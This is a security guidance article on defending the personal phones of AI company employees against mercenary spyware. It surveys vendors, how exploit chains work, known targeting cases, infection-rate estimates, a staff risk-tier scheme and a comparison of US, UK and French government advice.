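# Protecting the personal phones of AI company staff from mercenary spyware

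## How mercenary spyware takes over a phone, and what it finds on an AI employee's

Mercenary spyware, also called commercial spyware, is phone surveillance software that private firms develop and sell mainly to governments. Once it runs on a phone, its operator can read messages, copy files, track the owner's location and listen through the microphone, usually without the owner noticing. Public reports of its use mostly concern journalists, activists and politicians. But staff at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are also plausible targets, because they have information that governments would like to obtain and many carry a personal phone that their employer does not manage.

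### Who makes it and who buys it

The best-known mercenary spyware is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. TechSpot reported that investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds have bought the company. Pegasus is still in use, and *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reports an infection in Serbia in 2026. A competitor, Intellexa, sells spyware called Predator. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian.

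Customers for Paragon's Graphite spyware have included Italian intelligence agencies, as Wyoming Public Media (2026) reported, and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), so the country where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters is also a buyer. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Gary Peters asked ICE to account for a $2 million award for Graphite (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2026). The letter gives Paragon's present name as REDLattice.

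The UK's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that around 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion software, up from 80 in 2023, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). Buyers don't need to be skilled hackers, because vendors often sell a ready-made package for the whole operation, according to Google's yearly review of attacks, summarised in Decipher's *Google* (2026). Price limits buyers more than skill does. Apple says mercenary spyware attacks cost millions of dollars and target a very small number of specific individuals.

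### From a web page to control of the phone

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a device do what its owner did not permit. Modern phones isolate apps from one another and from the operating system, so a single exploit rarely gives an attacker control of the whole phone. Attackers therefore run several in sequence, called an exploit chain.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes one such chain in unusual detail. DarkSword worked against iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. From November 2025, Google's researchers saw several separate groups use it, including customers of the Turkish surveillance vendor PARS Defense and a suspected Russian espionage group. The chain uses six flaws, all of which Apple has since fixed. Three were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before the maker had released a fix.

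An attacker must first deliver an exploit to the phone. A zero-click attack requires no action from the phone's owner. For example, the phone may receive a message that triggers the exploit when the phone processes it. Pegasus has infected both iPhones and Android phones this way, according to 9to5Mac's *Investor group led by Hollywood producer to acquire iPhone spyware company NSO*. A one-click attack needs the owner to open a link or file. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) uses leaked company documents to show that Predator relies almost exclusively on one-click links. NSO, the maker of Pegasus, seems to use them too. In June 2026, WhatsApp's parent company, Meta, said that accounts linked to NSO had tried to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links, according to the digital rights group SMEX (2026).

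A wary target can ignore a malicious link, or give it to a forensic expert who may work out who sent it. Intellexa therefore built several ways to make a phone load the infection page without a click. If a mobile operator or internet provider cooperates, the customer can insert the link into the target's ordinary browsing, although the spread of encrypted websites has made this much harder. A newer system, Aladdin, shows the target a malicious advertisement on a normal website or in an app, and according to Intellexa's internal materials, viewing the advertisement is enough. Aladdin is designed to pick out the target by internet address, which a government can get most easily from mobile operators in its own country, so it is less certain to reach someone living abroad. Amnesty International also identified an attack on the radio hardware of certain Samsung phones. This attack requires the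 attacker to be nearby, and it is unclear whether anyone still uses it.

DarkSword reached phones through web pages. One group set up a fake Snapchat page that then redirected visitors to the real Snapchat site so that nothing looked wrong. The suspected Russian group altered genuine Ukrainian websites to load the exploit in an invisible frame. Visitors to those sites had no strange link to be suspicious of, so avoiding unknown links is sound advice but not a complete defence.

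Next, the attacker's code runs for the first time. A script on the page checks which version of iOS the phone runs and fetches the exploit that fits. Browsers run small programs, written in JavaScript, from the websites they visit, and are supposed to limit what those programs can do. DarkSword used a flaw in Safari's JavaScript engine to read and change memory that the page should never touch. It then used another flaw to bypass pointer authentication, a check that makes it harder to divert a running program to instructions of the attacker's choosing. In a zero-click attack through a messaging app, the equivalent step happens in the software that processes the incoming message.

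At this point the attacker controls very little, because Safari handles web pages inside a sandbox, a set of restrictions that keeps a program away from the rest of the phone. DarkSword escaped by moving from the process that displays web pages to the one that draws graphics, which has somewhat wider permissions, and then to a system service for media playback, which has wider permissions still.

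From that service, the chain attacked the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program can do. A flaw in how the kernel handles files let the attackers read and write the phone's memory directly. The kernel also keeps apps separate from one another, so whoever controls it can bypass that separation.

The spyware itself, called the implant, starts to run only at this point. Google's researchers found three implants at the end of DarkSword chains. The simplest, GHOSTBLADE, collects a large amount of data, sends it off the phone and then stops running. GHOSTKNIFE can also record audio, take screenshots and download more files from its operator's server. An implant can also gain abilities after the infection. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), which covers a different set of iPhone exploits, describes a loader that hides inside a system process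 with full privileges and downloads extra modules as its operator supplies them.

Some implants can survive a restart of the phone. This ability, called persistence, takes the attacker additional work. The Predator chain of 2023 combined flaws in the browser engine, the kernel and CoreTrust, the part of iOS that checks whether code carries a valid signature. In *Intellexa's Predator Exploit Chain*, Frielingsdorf lists persistent execution among the results. GHOSTBLADE suggests that an operator can often do without persistence. If the spyware sends out all the data it collects at once, restarting the phone the next morning won't prevent the theft.

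In the last stage, the spyware sends the data out. GHOSTBLADE uses ordinary web connections, which do not stand out among a phone's normal traffic. GHOSTBLADE and GHOSTKNIFE both delete crash reports, which might reveal the attack. To hide the operator's identity, Predator passes all the data through a chain of relay servers before it reaches a server in the customer's country.

The spyware vendor may also be able to see what its customers collect. A leaked training video from 2023 shows Intellexa staff connecting remotely to a live customer system, with at least ten customers listed in the connection software. NSO has long maintained that only its clients operate Pegasus and that its employees cannot see the intelligence. Starks (2026) reported in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that Tusk disputed this in December 2026. Amnesty International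 told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company running the delivery and relay servers and monitoring customer systems. That does not prove that NSO staff read what Pegasus collects, but it suggests that the company stays involved after it delivers the product.

Exploits can also spread beyond their first buyer. In February 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group captured parts of Coruna that a surveillance vendor's customer was using. By that summer the suspected Russian espionage group had it, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using fake financial websites to deliver it to anyone who visited with an iPhone. It is not known how these groups got it. By then only phones with old software were at risk, since Coruna's exploits work only up to a version of iOS released in December 2023. Still, Apple's description of a few hand-picked targets fits the first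 use of an exploit chain better than later ones.

### What the implant can reach

Once the attacker controls the kernel, the implant can in principle access anything the phone can. Rijtano writes that Predator gives its operator access to contacts, documents and messages, and can turn on the camera and microphone. According to the letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Graphite can do much the same and can also access location data.

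End-to-end encryption does not protect messages on an infected phone. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt a message on the sender's phone and decrypt it on the recipient's, so nobody in between can read it. But an implant runs on the phone itself, where the message is plain text on the screen and in the app's storage. Intellexa advertises access to Signal and WhatsApp, and 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* describes Paragon's software as able to read messages from encrypted apps. An infected phone also exposes messages from everyone who writes to it, however careful they are with their own phones.

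Sales brochures may exaggerate what the spyware can do. The DarkSword evidence is stronger because Google's researchers read the implants' code. GHOSTSABER, the implant that PARS Defense used, can upload every file belonging to a chosen app. The samples also contained commands for recording audio and reporting location, but not the code to carry them out. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects that a later download supplies the missing code. What a victim loses therefore depends partly on what the operator has bought and installed.

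### What an AI company employee's phone holds

There seems to be no published account of what AI company staff keep on their own phones, so we have to infer it from what implants are known to take and how people in technology companies ordinarily work.

Work chat is probably the richest source of information on the phone. Many employees read Slack or a similar app on their phones, and these apps keep copies of recent messages and files on the device. An implant that can upload all of an app's files can take those copies. Informal work conversations on WhatsApp or Signal are exposed as well.

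The phone often also helps the employee log in elsewhere, by providing the second proof of identity that companies commonly ask for besides the password. This may be a one-time code, which arrives by text message or is calculated by an authenticator app from a stored secret, or a request that the employee approves with a tap. GHOSTBLADE copies the iPhone's message database, which includes text messages, and its keychain, which stores passwords and other secrets. It is less certain that the spyware could approve a request. None of the commands that Google's researchers listed for the DarkSword implants presses an "approve" button, but the lack of one is little reassurance because GHOSTSABER can run any additional code its operator sends.

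Saved sessions may matter more than codes. After a login, a website stores a small file called a cookie in the browser so that the user does not have to log in again on every page. Someone who copies the cookie can sometimes enter the account from another device without a password or code, until the session expires or the company notices. GHOSTBLADE takes Safari's cookies, which may include a session for company email or documents if the employee has opened them in the phone's browser.

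Spyware can use the microphone to capture things nobody wrote down. A phone on a meeting table or in a pocket at lunch can pick up research results, plans for the next model, complaints about colleagues, or details of how the company protects its systems, even if the employee has never installed a work app. Speech is therefore the hardest item on the list to remove by technical means.

Contacts, calendars and location history together show who works with whom, who attends which meetings and when someone is travelling. An attacker can use them to choose the next target and write a convincing message to that person. GHOSTBLADE collects all three, along with the names and passwords of known Wi-Fi networks.

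It also collects hidden photos, notes, browsing history, health records and data from cryptocurrency wallets. These may be more useful for blackmail than anything about work. A blackmailer who threatens to expose an employee's affair, illness or debt might get that employee to do things inside the company that spyware could not do from outside.

Staff have no ordinary reason to put model weights on a phone. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. For the largest models, they take up hundreds of gigabytes or more on servers in data centres. To steal them, an attacker would have to use something from the phone to get access to those servers, which may or may not be practical.

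### Why a company laptop is easier to protect

A company owns the laptops it issues, so it can decide which programs run on them, force updates, record suspicious activity and replace a machine if something looks wrong. A personal phone belongs to the employee, who chooses the model, the apps and when to update. The employer can ask to install mobile device management (MDM), software that sets rules on a phone and checks its state, but staff may reasonably hesitate to give their employer that role on the device that holds their private lives.

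More strangers can also reach an employee's phone than a company laptop. The company can filter the email that reaches its laptops, but it can't control WhatsApp messages to an employee's private number or the advertisements in a weather app.

Even with an employee's cooperation, the security team can see only part of what happens on the phone. Phone makers confine every app to its own area, so even security apps cannot freely search the memory or files of other programs. An implant that controls the kernel can, so the attacker sees more of the phone than the defender does. TechRepublic's *Apple Alerts iPhone Users to Mercenary Spyware Attacks* calls it extremely difficult to know whether a device is infected without detailed forensic analysis. On a personal phone, that analysis may expose the owner's messages, photographs and medical details to an examiner, and the employer needs the owner's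 consent before it can begin.

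## Deciding which staff are likely targets: the known cases

A security team cannot give every employee the same attention, so it has to estimate whose phones an attacker would pay to infect. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of mercenary spyware on an AI company employee's phone. Foreign governments' interest in these companies is better established. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider, who thinks spies target big technology companies much as they target countries. The evidence about phones, though, comes mostly from people in other jobs.

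The public record is also skewed toward journalists and activists, who have reasons to speak out and research groups that will examine their phones. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the first people to go public about the warnings, sent in late October 2026, included a reporter and a documentary filmmaker. An engineer whose employer prefers discretion may tell nobody outside the company. The lack of a confirmed case among AI company staff is therefore weak evidence that none have been targeted.

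### The NICKNAME phones

The nearest thing to such a case comes from iVerify, which sells phone security software. iVerify (2025) announced in June that it had found six iPhones it believed an attacker had targeted. It had been investigating anomalies on the phones of people affiliated with political campaigns, media organisations, AI companies and governments in the United States and European Union. It named none of them. Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S.* mentions only one AI company.

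The suspected way in was an iMessage feature that lets users share a name and photo with their contacts. The recipient's phone processes these as a "Nickname Update". In iOS versions up to 18.1.1, one part of the messaging software could change the data in an update while another part was still reading it, which could corrupt the phone's memory and crash the program. An attacker who could control the corruption might use it as one step in a zero-click attack. iVerify called the flaw NICKNAME, and Apple fixed it in iOS 18.3. In iVerify's tests, an update went through only if the sender and recipient had already been in contact, so a stranger would have needed a way around that restriction.

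The technical report, iVerify's *What’s in a (Nick)name*, explains why crashes led the company to suspect an attack. A phone writes a log when a program crashes, and exploits that go wrong often cause crashes. iVerify collected logs from nearly 50,000 phones between April 2024 and January 2025. Crashes linked to Nickname Updates were extremely rare, although iVerify's figures differ. The report's table puts them at 0.0016% of all crash logs, its text at under 0.001%, and the announcement at 0.0001%. These crashes occurred only on the phones of people iVerify considered likely targets.

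Further evidence came from two phones. One belonged to a senior EU official and crashed about thirty days before Apple sent the official a threat notification, its warning of a probable spyware attack. On the other, folders for message attachments were changed and emptied about 20 seconds after a crash. Spyware has removed its traces this way before, but iVerify acknowledges that the owner may have deleted a lot of messages. The report puts the deletions 20 seconds after a crash "on two occasions", but its timeline lists only one such crash, with the second round of deletions 80 days later.

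iVerify concluded with moderate confidence that someone had tried to exploit the phones and had succeeded on at least one. Its announcement is bolder and counts two phones with clear signs of success.

The rarity of the crashes proves little by itself, because this flaw causes a crash only when two operations collide at the wrong moment, and accidental collisions would be rare too. It matters more whose phones crashed. The announcement reports four phones with signs of NICKNAME. If people at high risk owned a tenth of the phones in the sample, the chance that four unrelated accidents would all happen to them is 1 in 10,000, but if they owned half, it is 1 in 16. Axios counts only three phones with unusual crashes, which would further weaken the argument against coincidence.

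iVerify says that most of its users are ordinary consumers and employees, but it does not give the proportion at high risk. Its high-risk group includes people at technology companies, and so does its list of ordinary customers. The calculation also assumes that iVerify decided who counted as high-risk before it saw which phones had crashed.

Apple confirmed the bug but denied the attack. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, told Axios that the company would "strongly disagree with the claims of a targeted attack". He said that Apple's data from iPhones pointed to a conventional software bug and that iVerify had not supplied meaningful technical evidence to the contrary. Apple's denial should be taken seriously because it presumably has crash data from far more phones than iVerify does, but it has not published those data. Each company has a commercial interest in its own account.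 NowSecure (2025), another security vendor, found iVerify's analysis credible and saw similarities to crashes from earlier zero-click attacks.

The flaw was real, and phones belonging to plausible targets crashed in a way that fits an attack. Nobody has published an implant, a complete exploit chain or any sign of what an attacker took. iVerify thinks the circumstances could point to China, because every victim had previously been targeted by Chinese hackers, done business of interest to the Chinese Communist Party or campaigned against it. If that is right, the attacker may have used its own tool rather than mercenary spyware. The report is a good reason to protect AI company staff, but it is not proof that anyone has hacked them.

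### Targets chosen for their knowledge, position or employer

A developer of hacking tools is probably the closest match to an AI researcher among the known targets. In *Apple alerts exploit developer that his iPhone was targeted with government spyware* (2025), Franceschi-Bicchierai of TechCrunch reported that the man had worked for Trenchant, part of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant suspected him of leaking company tools and fired him. Weeks later, Apple warned him that someone had targeted his personal iPhone with mercenary spyware. He believes he was targeted because of the accusation, which he says was false. A warning from Apple is strong evidence of an attempt, but it does not show how the attacker tried to get in, whether the attack succeeded or what the attacker obtained.

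Trenchant's secrets are worth stealing. TechNadu's *US Contractor Trenchant Reportedly Linked to Global iPhone Hacking Toolkit Coruna* cites two former L3Harris employees who said Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, the set of iPhone exploits that later reached Russian spies and Chinese criminals. The developer had already lost his job when the warning came, and AI researchers, like exploit developers, still have what they know after they leave.

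Some attackers seem to choose people by employer and location. *NSO Group spyware used to hack State Department employees* (Suderman, Tucker and Bajak, December 2021) reported that someone had used Pegasus to hack the iPhones of 11 US State Department employees in Uganda. They included foreign service officers and, apparently, local Ugandan staff. The journalists relied on one unnamed person familiar with the investigation, but Apple had also sent the employees warnings, so the targeting is fairly certain. The journalists did not report how the spyware got onto the phones, and it was not known which NSO customer was responsible or what information it wanted.

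NSO said at the time that its software could not hack phones based in the United States. If that was true, an engineer in San Francisco had some protection from Pegasus that a colleague in a foreign office may have lacked. Other vendors' products may not have the same restriction.

The evidence is much better for Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist who sat in the European Parliament until 2024. *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues, 2026) found with high confidence that Pegasus infected his iPhone in October 2022 and again in March 2023, when he was a substitute member of the committee investigating Pegasus. The first infection was a zero-click attack through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices, and the second probably used the same exploit.

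Citizen Lab found the infections only in May 2026, when Kouloglou asked it to check his phone. Apple had warned him on three dates, the first four days before the second infection, but The Record reports that he never saw the warnings.

It is not known what the attacker took, but the spyware could have collected a lot. In October 2022 the committee's members were discussing a draft report, mostly by text message and email. On the day of the first infection Kouloglou was in hospital, where a journalist who was a victim of Predator visited him. The spyware could have recorded that conversation and those with his doctors. Both infections happened while the committee was working intensely, which suggests that the attacker may have been interested in a particular part of its work as well as in Kouloglou himself.

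Scott-Railton and colleagues also mention two Catalan members of the European Parliament, Clara Ponsatí and Carles Puigdemont, who were targeted through their staff or relatives. A search for likely targets that covered only senior people would have missed the phones of those staff or relatives.

Business people can be targets too. Francesco Gaetano Caltagirone, one of Italy's richest men, was central to a large banking deal that involved the government. Angius (2025) reports in *Prominent Italian businessman also among the targets of Paragon spyware* that in December 2024 someone added his number to a WhatsApp group of people he knew. The group contained a PDF file and soon disappeared. Other victims describe the same method, which infected a phone without the owner opening the file.

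On 31 January 2025, WhatsApp warned Caltagirone and about 90 other users that spyware had targeted them, and Citizen Lab identified it as Paragon's Graphite. But someone reset his phone after the warning, which destroyed the evidence, so no one can confirm from the phone that it was infected or say what he lost. His case is also puzzling because he had an iPhone, and experts had thought that the WhatsApp flaw worked only on Android. Paganini (2025) reports in *A new Italian citizen was targeted with Paragon’s Graphite spyware* that Francesco Nicodemo, a political adviser, also received one of the January warnings.

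Jeff Bezos is the best-known technology executive in such a case, but experts dispute whether anyone hacked his phone. On 1 May 2018, when he was Amazon's chief executive, he received a large video file from the WhatsApp account of Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince. Fortune (2020) reports that in February 2019 an unnamed intelligence official advised Bezos's security adviser to have the phone examined. The consultancy FTI examined it. According to FTI's report, which Vice quotes, the phone had been sending about 430 kilobytes a day before the video arrived. Within hours of the video's arrival this rose to 126 megabytes, and it averaged 101 megabytes a day for months afterwards.

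CyberScoop reported that FTI concluded with "medium to high confidence" that the crown prince had hacked the phone. But FTI found no malicious code, according to MIT Technology Review's *UN calls for investigation of Saudis allegedly hacking Jeff Bezos*, and GeekWire notes that the examiners could not get full access because they lacked the password for the phone's backups. FTI also considered it practically impossible to decrypt the file that had delivered the video. Inquirer's *Questions linger over investigation into Jeff Bezos' hacking* reports that Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab disputed this.

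The jump in outgoing data fits spyware, but a change in how the phone backs up photos might also cause one. Even if the figures are right, they don't show what the data contained. The case is too uncertain to support much more than the point that a message from a known contact can be suspect, and Caltagirone's WhatsApp group is better evidence for that.

### How common infections are

A company cannot estimate from individual cases how many of its staff are likely to be targeted. iVerify has published the closest figures to an infection rate, but they don't measure the rate in the general population.

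In 2024 iVerify invited users of its app to scan their phones for known traces of spyware, and found seven Pegasus infections among 2,500 users. It reported a rate of 2.5 per 1,000, although seven in 2,500 is 2.8 per 1,000. AppleInsider puts the number of users at about 3,000, which may explain the difference. Help Net Security's *How widespread is mercenary spyware?* counts "six (possibly seven)" infections and dates them from 2021 to 2023. Because the rate includes infections from several years, it is not the share of phones that had spyware on the day of the scan.

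A larger set of scans gave a much lower rate. Frielingsdorf (2025), in *How Democratizing Threat Hunting is Changing Mobile Security*, reported 11 new detections on more than 18,000 phones, or about 0.6 per 1,000. Most of the victims were business executives.

Everyone in these samples chose to take part. CyberScoop notes that the first group were volunteers with a $0.99 version of iVerify's app. People who pay for a spyware scanner, even a cheap one, are more likely than most to have a reason to worry. The rate therefore depends heavily on who volunteers, and it fell by more than three quarters when the pool grew. Nobody knows how much more likely infected people were to volunteer, so the rate can't be corrected for this.

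A rough cost estimate also suggests that the first rate is far too high for the general public. At 2.5 per 1,000, a city of a million phone users would have 2,500 infected phones. Experts told Angius that an attack costs around half a million euros per target, so infecting those phones would cost about €1.25 billion. Italy's entire contract with Paragon was worth about €30 million, according to his sources.

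The scans can also miss infections, because they look for known traces of spyware and an implant may delete those traces. A company could learn more by scanning a random sample of staff who consent, but even a few hundred clean scans would not rule out one or two successful attacks on the people who matter most.

### Sorting staff into three tiers

There seems to be no public standard for ranking AI company staff by spyware risk. The scheme here is a judgement based on the cases above. It puts those who most need protection in tier 1 and begins with access, because a phone is worth attacking mainly for what its owner knows, decides or can log in to:

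- **Tier 1:** people who can copy model weights or grant others that ability, who run the company's security systems, or who take its most important decisions.
- **Tier 2:** people with ordinary access to unreleased research, security plans or confidential talks with governments.
- **Tier 3:** everyone else.

A person then moves up one tier if any of three other factors is strong. One is public profile. Citizen Lab found that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, who had prominently supported Serbia's student protests. Attackers have also targeted people who write about AI and may have no access to the models. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes how a China-aligned group impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal AI policy experts' logins. This suggests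 who interests such groups, although the attack did not use phone spyware.

Travel raises the risk because a government has more ways to attack a phone on its own territory, for instance with the help of a local mobile operator. Staff based in a foreign office face that risk all year.

The last factor, exposure through nationality or family, is strong if a government that wants the company's secrets has leverage over the employee's relatives or already watches the employee because of activism or earlier work. iVerify's suspected victims had that kind of history with China. Scott-Railton and colleagues believe the Pegasus customer behind Kouloglou's 2022 infection also targeted Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists living in Europe.

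Assistants and partners go in the same tier as the person they are close to. An assistant may see nearly everything in an executive's inbox and calendar, and a partner's phone can pick up conversations at home. The company can offer relatives help but can't require them to accept it.

The table applies these rules to some invented examples.

| Person | Access | What else counts | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
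| Chief executive | High | Public profile, travel | 1 |
| Chief executive's assistant | High, through the executive's accounts | Close to someone in tier 1 | 1 |
| Engineer who administers the servers that hold model weights | High | Nothing | 1 |
| That engineer's husband, a teacher | None | Close to someone in tier 1 | 1 |
| Researcher on an unreleased model, with parents in a country whose government wants it | Medium | Family exposure | 1 |
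| Researcher on the same model | Medium | Nothing | 2 |
| Policy analyst whom newspapers often quote | Low | Public profile | 2 |
| Recruiter based in a foreign office | Low | Travel | 2 |
| Accountant at headquarters | Low | Nothing | 3 |

Anyone who has received a threat notification belongs in tier 1 whatever their job, because attackers come back. Pegasus infected Kouloglou's phone twice, and one of the journalists in Smalley's report had received three warnings from Apple in 2026 alone. The Trenchant case is a reason to keep people in their tier for some months after they leave. A company might also move a team to a higher tier for a few weeks before a major release or during a negotiation with a government, since Kouloglou and Caltagirone became targets while they were working on something that mattered to others.

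The security team should consider what a particular government could do to a particular employee, not just the employee's nationality, because two researchers with the same passport may face completely different risks. The team often can't know about a threatened relative unless the employee mentions it. It should therefore ask privately, make the answer voluntary and promise that a higher tier brings more help and never less trust or access. If staff suspect that their answer could get them taken off a project, those most at risk will have the most reason to withhold it.

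Tier 3 still carries some risk, because not every attacker picks out individuals. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign*, describes how a Russian espionage group planted code on genuine websites, including that of a major US chemical industry association. The code could steal passwords and messages from vulnerable phones, in some cases without a click. An accountant who visits an infected site on an outdated phone could therefore be a victim without being individually targeted.

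## Setting a baseline from government guidance for highly targeted people

Once a company has sorted its staff into tiers, it has to decide what each tier should do. It can base its minimum standard on the phone security advice that several governments publish for people whom foreign spies may target. But the agencies that wrote this advice did not write it for AI companies, and most had attacks other than mercenary spyware in mind.

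### Whom the agencies address, and against what

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) after hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into telephone networks. The hackers stole customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people. The guidance is for people in senior government or political positions, although anyone can apply it. It advises them to assume that someone could intercept or alter anything that passes between their phones and the internet.

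Only three of CISA's thirteen recommendations for iPhone owners directly make the phone harder to infect with spyware: installing updates, buying recent hardware and turning on Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional setting that disables or restricts risky features. Most of the others address different threats by protecting accounts or data sent over a network.

A year later, CISA addressed spyware in a November 2025 alert, which DefendEdge reproduces in *Spyware Allows Cyber Threat Actors to Target Users of Messaging Applications*. The alert warned that several groups were using commercial spyware against users of messaging apps, sometimes with zero-click exploits. Some of the cases behind the alert were much cruder than Pegasus. SecurityWeek mentions ClayRat, which reached Android users in Russia disguised as WhatsApp.

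CISA updated its guidance at the same time. TechChannel News' *CISA updates security guidance amid growing spyware and phishing tactics* lists four additions: watching for impostors, distrusting unexpected security alerts, setting messages to expire, and checking which devices are linked to a messaging account. None of these would stop a zero-click attack. According to Captain Compliance's *CISA’s Fresh Mobile Security Playbook*, the guidance is now also intended for people in military roles.

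The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was mainly concerned with targeted emails that lead to a malicious link or website. Its *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* (2024) lists people in politics, academia, journalism and law as high-risk. Computer Weekly considered the agency's advice equally useful to business leaders, researchers and scientists whose organisations face industrial espionage. ADS Advance's *NCSC warns of messaging app targeting* (2026) reproduces the broader definition the NCSC had by April 2026, which covers anyone whose work or public status gives them access to, or influence over, sensitive information that could interest an attacker. Many AI company employees fit that definition.

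NCSC New Zealand's *Cyber security guidance for high-profile individuals* comes even closer to describing AI researchers. It covers academics and advisers with expertise in "a field of geostrategic interest", as well as people who help govern large listed companies.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the oldest of these lists. ASIS International's *Device security 101 best practices for phones* dates it to September 2021. The list covers malicious attachments, untrusted charging cables and eavesdropping through the microphone, for which the NSA suggests a phone case that drowns out the sound of the room. The NSA also advises against sensitive conversations near a phone unless it is set up for secure calls, which suggests the agency was thinking of people who handle government secrets.

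France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has the experience most relevant to companies. Over three years, it handled multiple phones compromised by spyware. The victims worked in senior government bodies or sat on the executive committees of companies in strategic sectors, and in most cases the attackers had targeted their personal phones. These are only the cases that reached ANSSI, so they can't show how common such infections are. But they are better evidence than any job list that company executives are targets and that attackers target phones the employer doesn't manage.

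### What the agencies recommend

The table includes the later additions from CISA and the NCSC. The NSA column follows ASIS International's list. The French column combines ANSSI's *10 règles d’hygiène numérique concernant les téléphones mobiles* (2025), which gives ten rules for phone users in general, with Cyberwarzone's *French government advises against biometric phone security*, which summarizes the agency's longer report. A dash does not mean an agency opposes the measure.

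| | CISA (US) | NCSC (UK) | NSA (US) | ANSSI (France) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messaging | Use only end-to-end encrypted apps | Use the employer's service for work; keep sensitive information off messaging apps | No sensitive conversations by text message | Encrypted apps for sensitive information; no SMS |
| Login methods | Security keys or passkeys; no codes by SMS | Authenticator app; passkeys where available | — | — |
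| SIM protection | PIN on the mobile account | — | — | — |
| VPNs | No personal VPN; an employer's is a separate matter | — | — | Use one on public Wi-Fi |
| Hardened modes | Lockdown Mode | Lockdown Mode | — | Lockdown Mode; Advanced Protection on Android |
| Updates | Automatic, with a weekly check | Automatic; replace phones that no longer get them | As soon as available | As soon as possible |
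| Restarts | — | — | Weekly | Regularly |
| App permissions | Remove any that an app doesn't need | — | Turn off location when not needed | — |

### Where the advice conflicts

CISA and ANSSI disagree most clearly about virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a phone's traffic through an encrypted connection to another organisation's server. CISA advises against personal VPNs because users have to trust the VPN provider instead of the internet provider, and many VPN providers have questionable security and privacy policies. ANSSI is more worried about the local network. Security Affairs' *CERT-FR recommends completely deactivate Wi-Fi whenever it’s not in use* explains that weaknesses in Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile networks can let attackers intercept data or deliver spyware.

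A VPN run by the employer addresses both concerns. It might also hinder two of the ways Intellexa delivers Predator, although nobody seems to have tested this. The encrypted connection would make it hard for a mobile operator to insert an infection link into the phone's traffic, and the VPN would hide the IP address that Aladdin, Intellexa's advertising system, uses to pick out its target. Apple's iCloud Private Relay, which CISA recommends, also hides the address, but only in Safari, so it would not help against an advertisement in a weather app.

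CISA tells people to use encrypted messaging apps such as Signal, while the NCSC tells them not to send sensitive information through messaging apps. CISA recommends encryption because it defeats hackers inside the telephone network. The NCSC was responding to Russia-based hackers who take over people's messaging accounts, which encryption does not prevent. A company can follow both agencies' advice by keeping work on its own chat service and asking staff to use an encrypted app for private conversations.

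Hackers can take over a messaging account without spyware. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) describes hackers who pose as Signal's support staff and ask for the key to the victim's message backup. Whoever has the key can read old messages and take over the account. The key keeps working even if the victim opens a new account with the same number, so the victim has to generate a new one in the app's settings. A new key doesn't protect a backup the hackers have already downloaded.

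CISA and the NCSC both recommend disappearing messages, which limit what an intruder can find, but they also warn about duties to keep records. A company involved in a lawsuit may have to preserve work messages, so its lawyers should set the rule for deleting them.

The agencies' advice on logins has partly converged. The NCSC's 2024 leaflet recommends an app that generates codes. CISA considers such codes good enough only for less valuable accounts, because a victim can be tricked into typing one into a fake login page. For important accounts, it recommends FIDO, a login standard that uses a physical security key or a passkey (a secret stored by a phone or password manager). Both work only with the genuine website, so an attacker's fake page can't collect anything usable. The NCSC now recommends passkeys too.

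CISA prefers physical keys where people can use them. They also help if the phone is infected, because the secret is not stored on the phone. But a physical key can't stop an implant from copying the session cookie after the employee has logged in.

Only the NSA and ANSSI recommend restarting the phone, which ANSSI says can limit the effects of an implant that doesn't survive a restart. The first version of CISA's guidance dealt with telephone networks, and restarting a phone does nothing to stop a hacker inside the network.

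CISA's 2024 list also leaves out ad blocking, which has since become more relevant. Starks (2026) reported in *Senators say targeted ads are a security risk* that Citizen Lab had linked the advertising vendor Discover-Tech to mercenary spyware. The findings renewed calls to ban targeted ads on US government devices, while Google and the trade group IAB Europe defended their vetting of advertisers.

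### Protecting the phone number, texts and calls

An attacker who controls someone's phone number can receive their login codes and reset their passwords. In SIM swapping, the attacker persuades the mobile operator to move the number to their own SIM card. CISA therefore recommends setting a PIN on the mobile account, which the operator requires before moving the number. The PIN will stop some impostors, but it offers little protection against a dishonest employee of the operator, a government that can give the operator orders, or hackers who already control the operator's systems.

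It is safer to rely less on the phone number for logging in. Text messages are not encrypted, so anyone with access to the operator's network can read the codes in them. Staff should set up a security key or passkey and then switch off SMS codes separately for each account, because the codes often keep working after the new method is added. They should start with email, since whoever controls it can usually reset other passwords. Some services still use text messages for account recovery, so an employee may not be able to remove them entirely.

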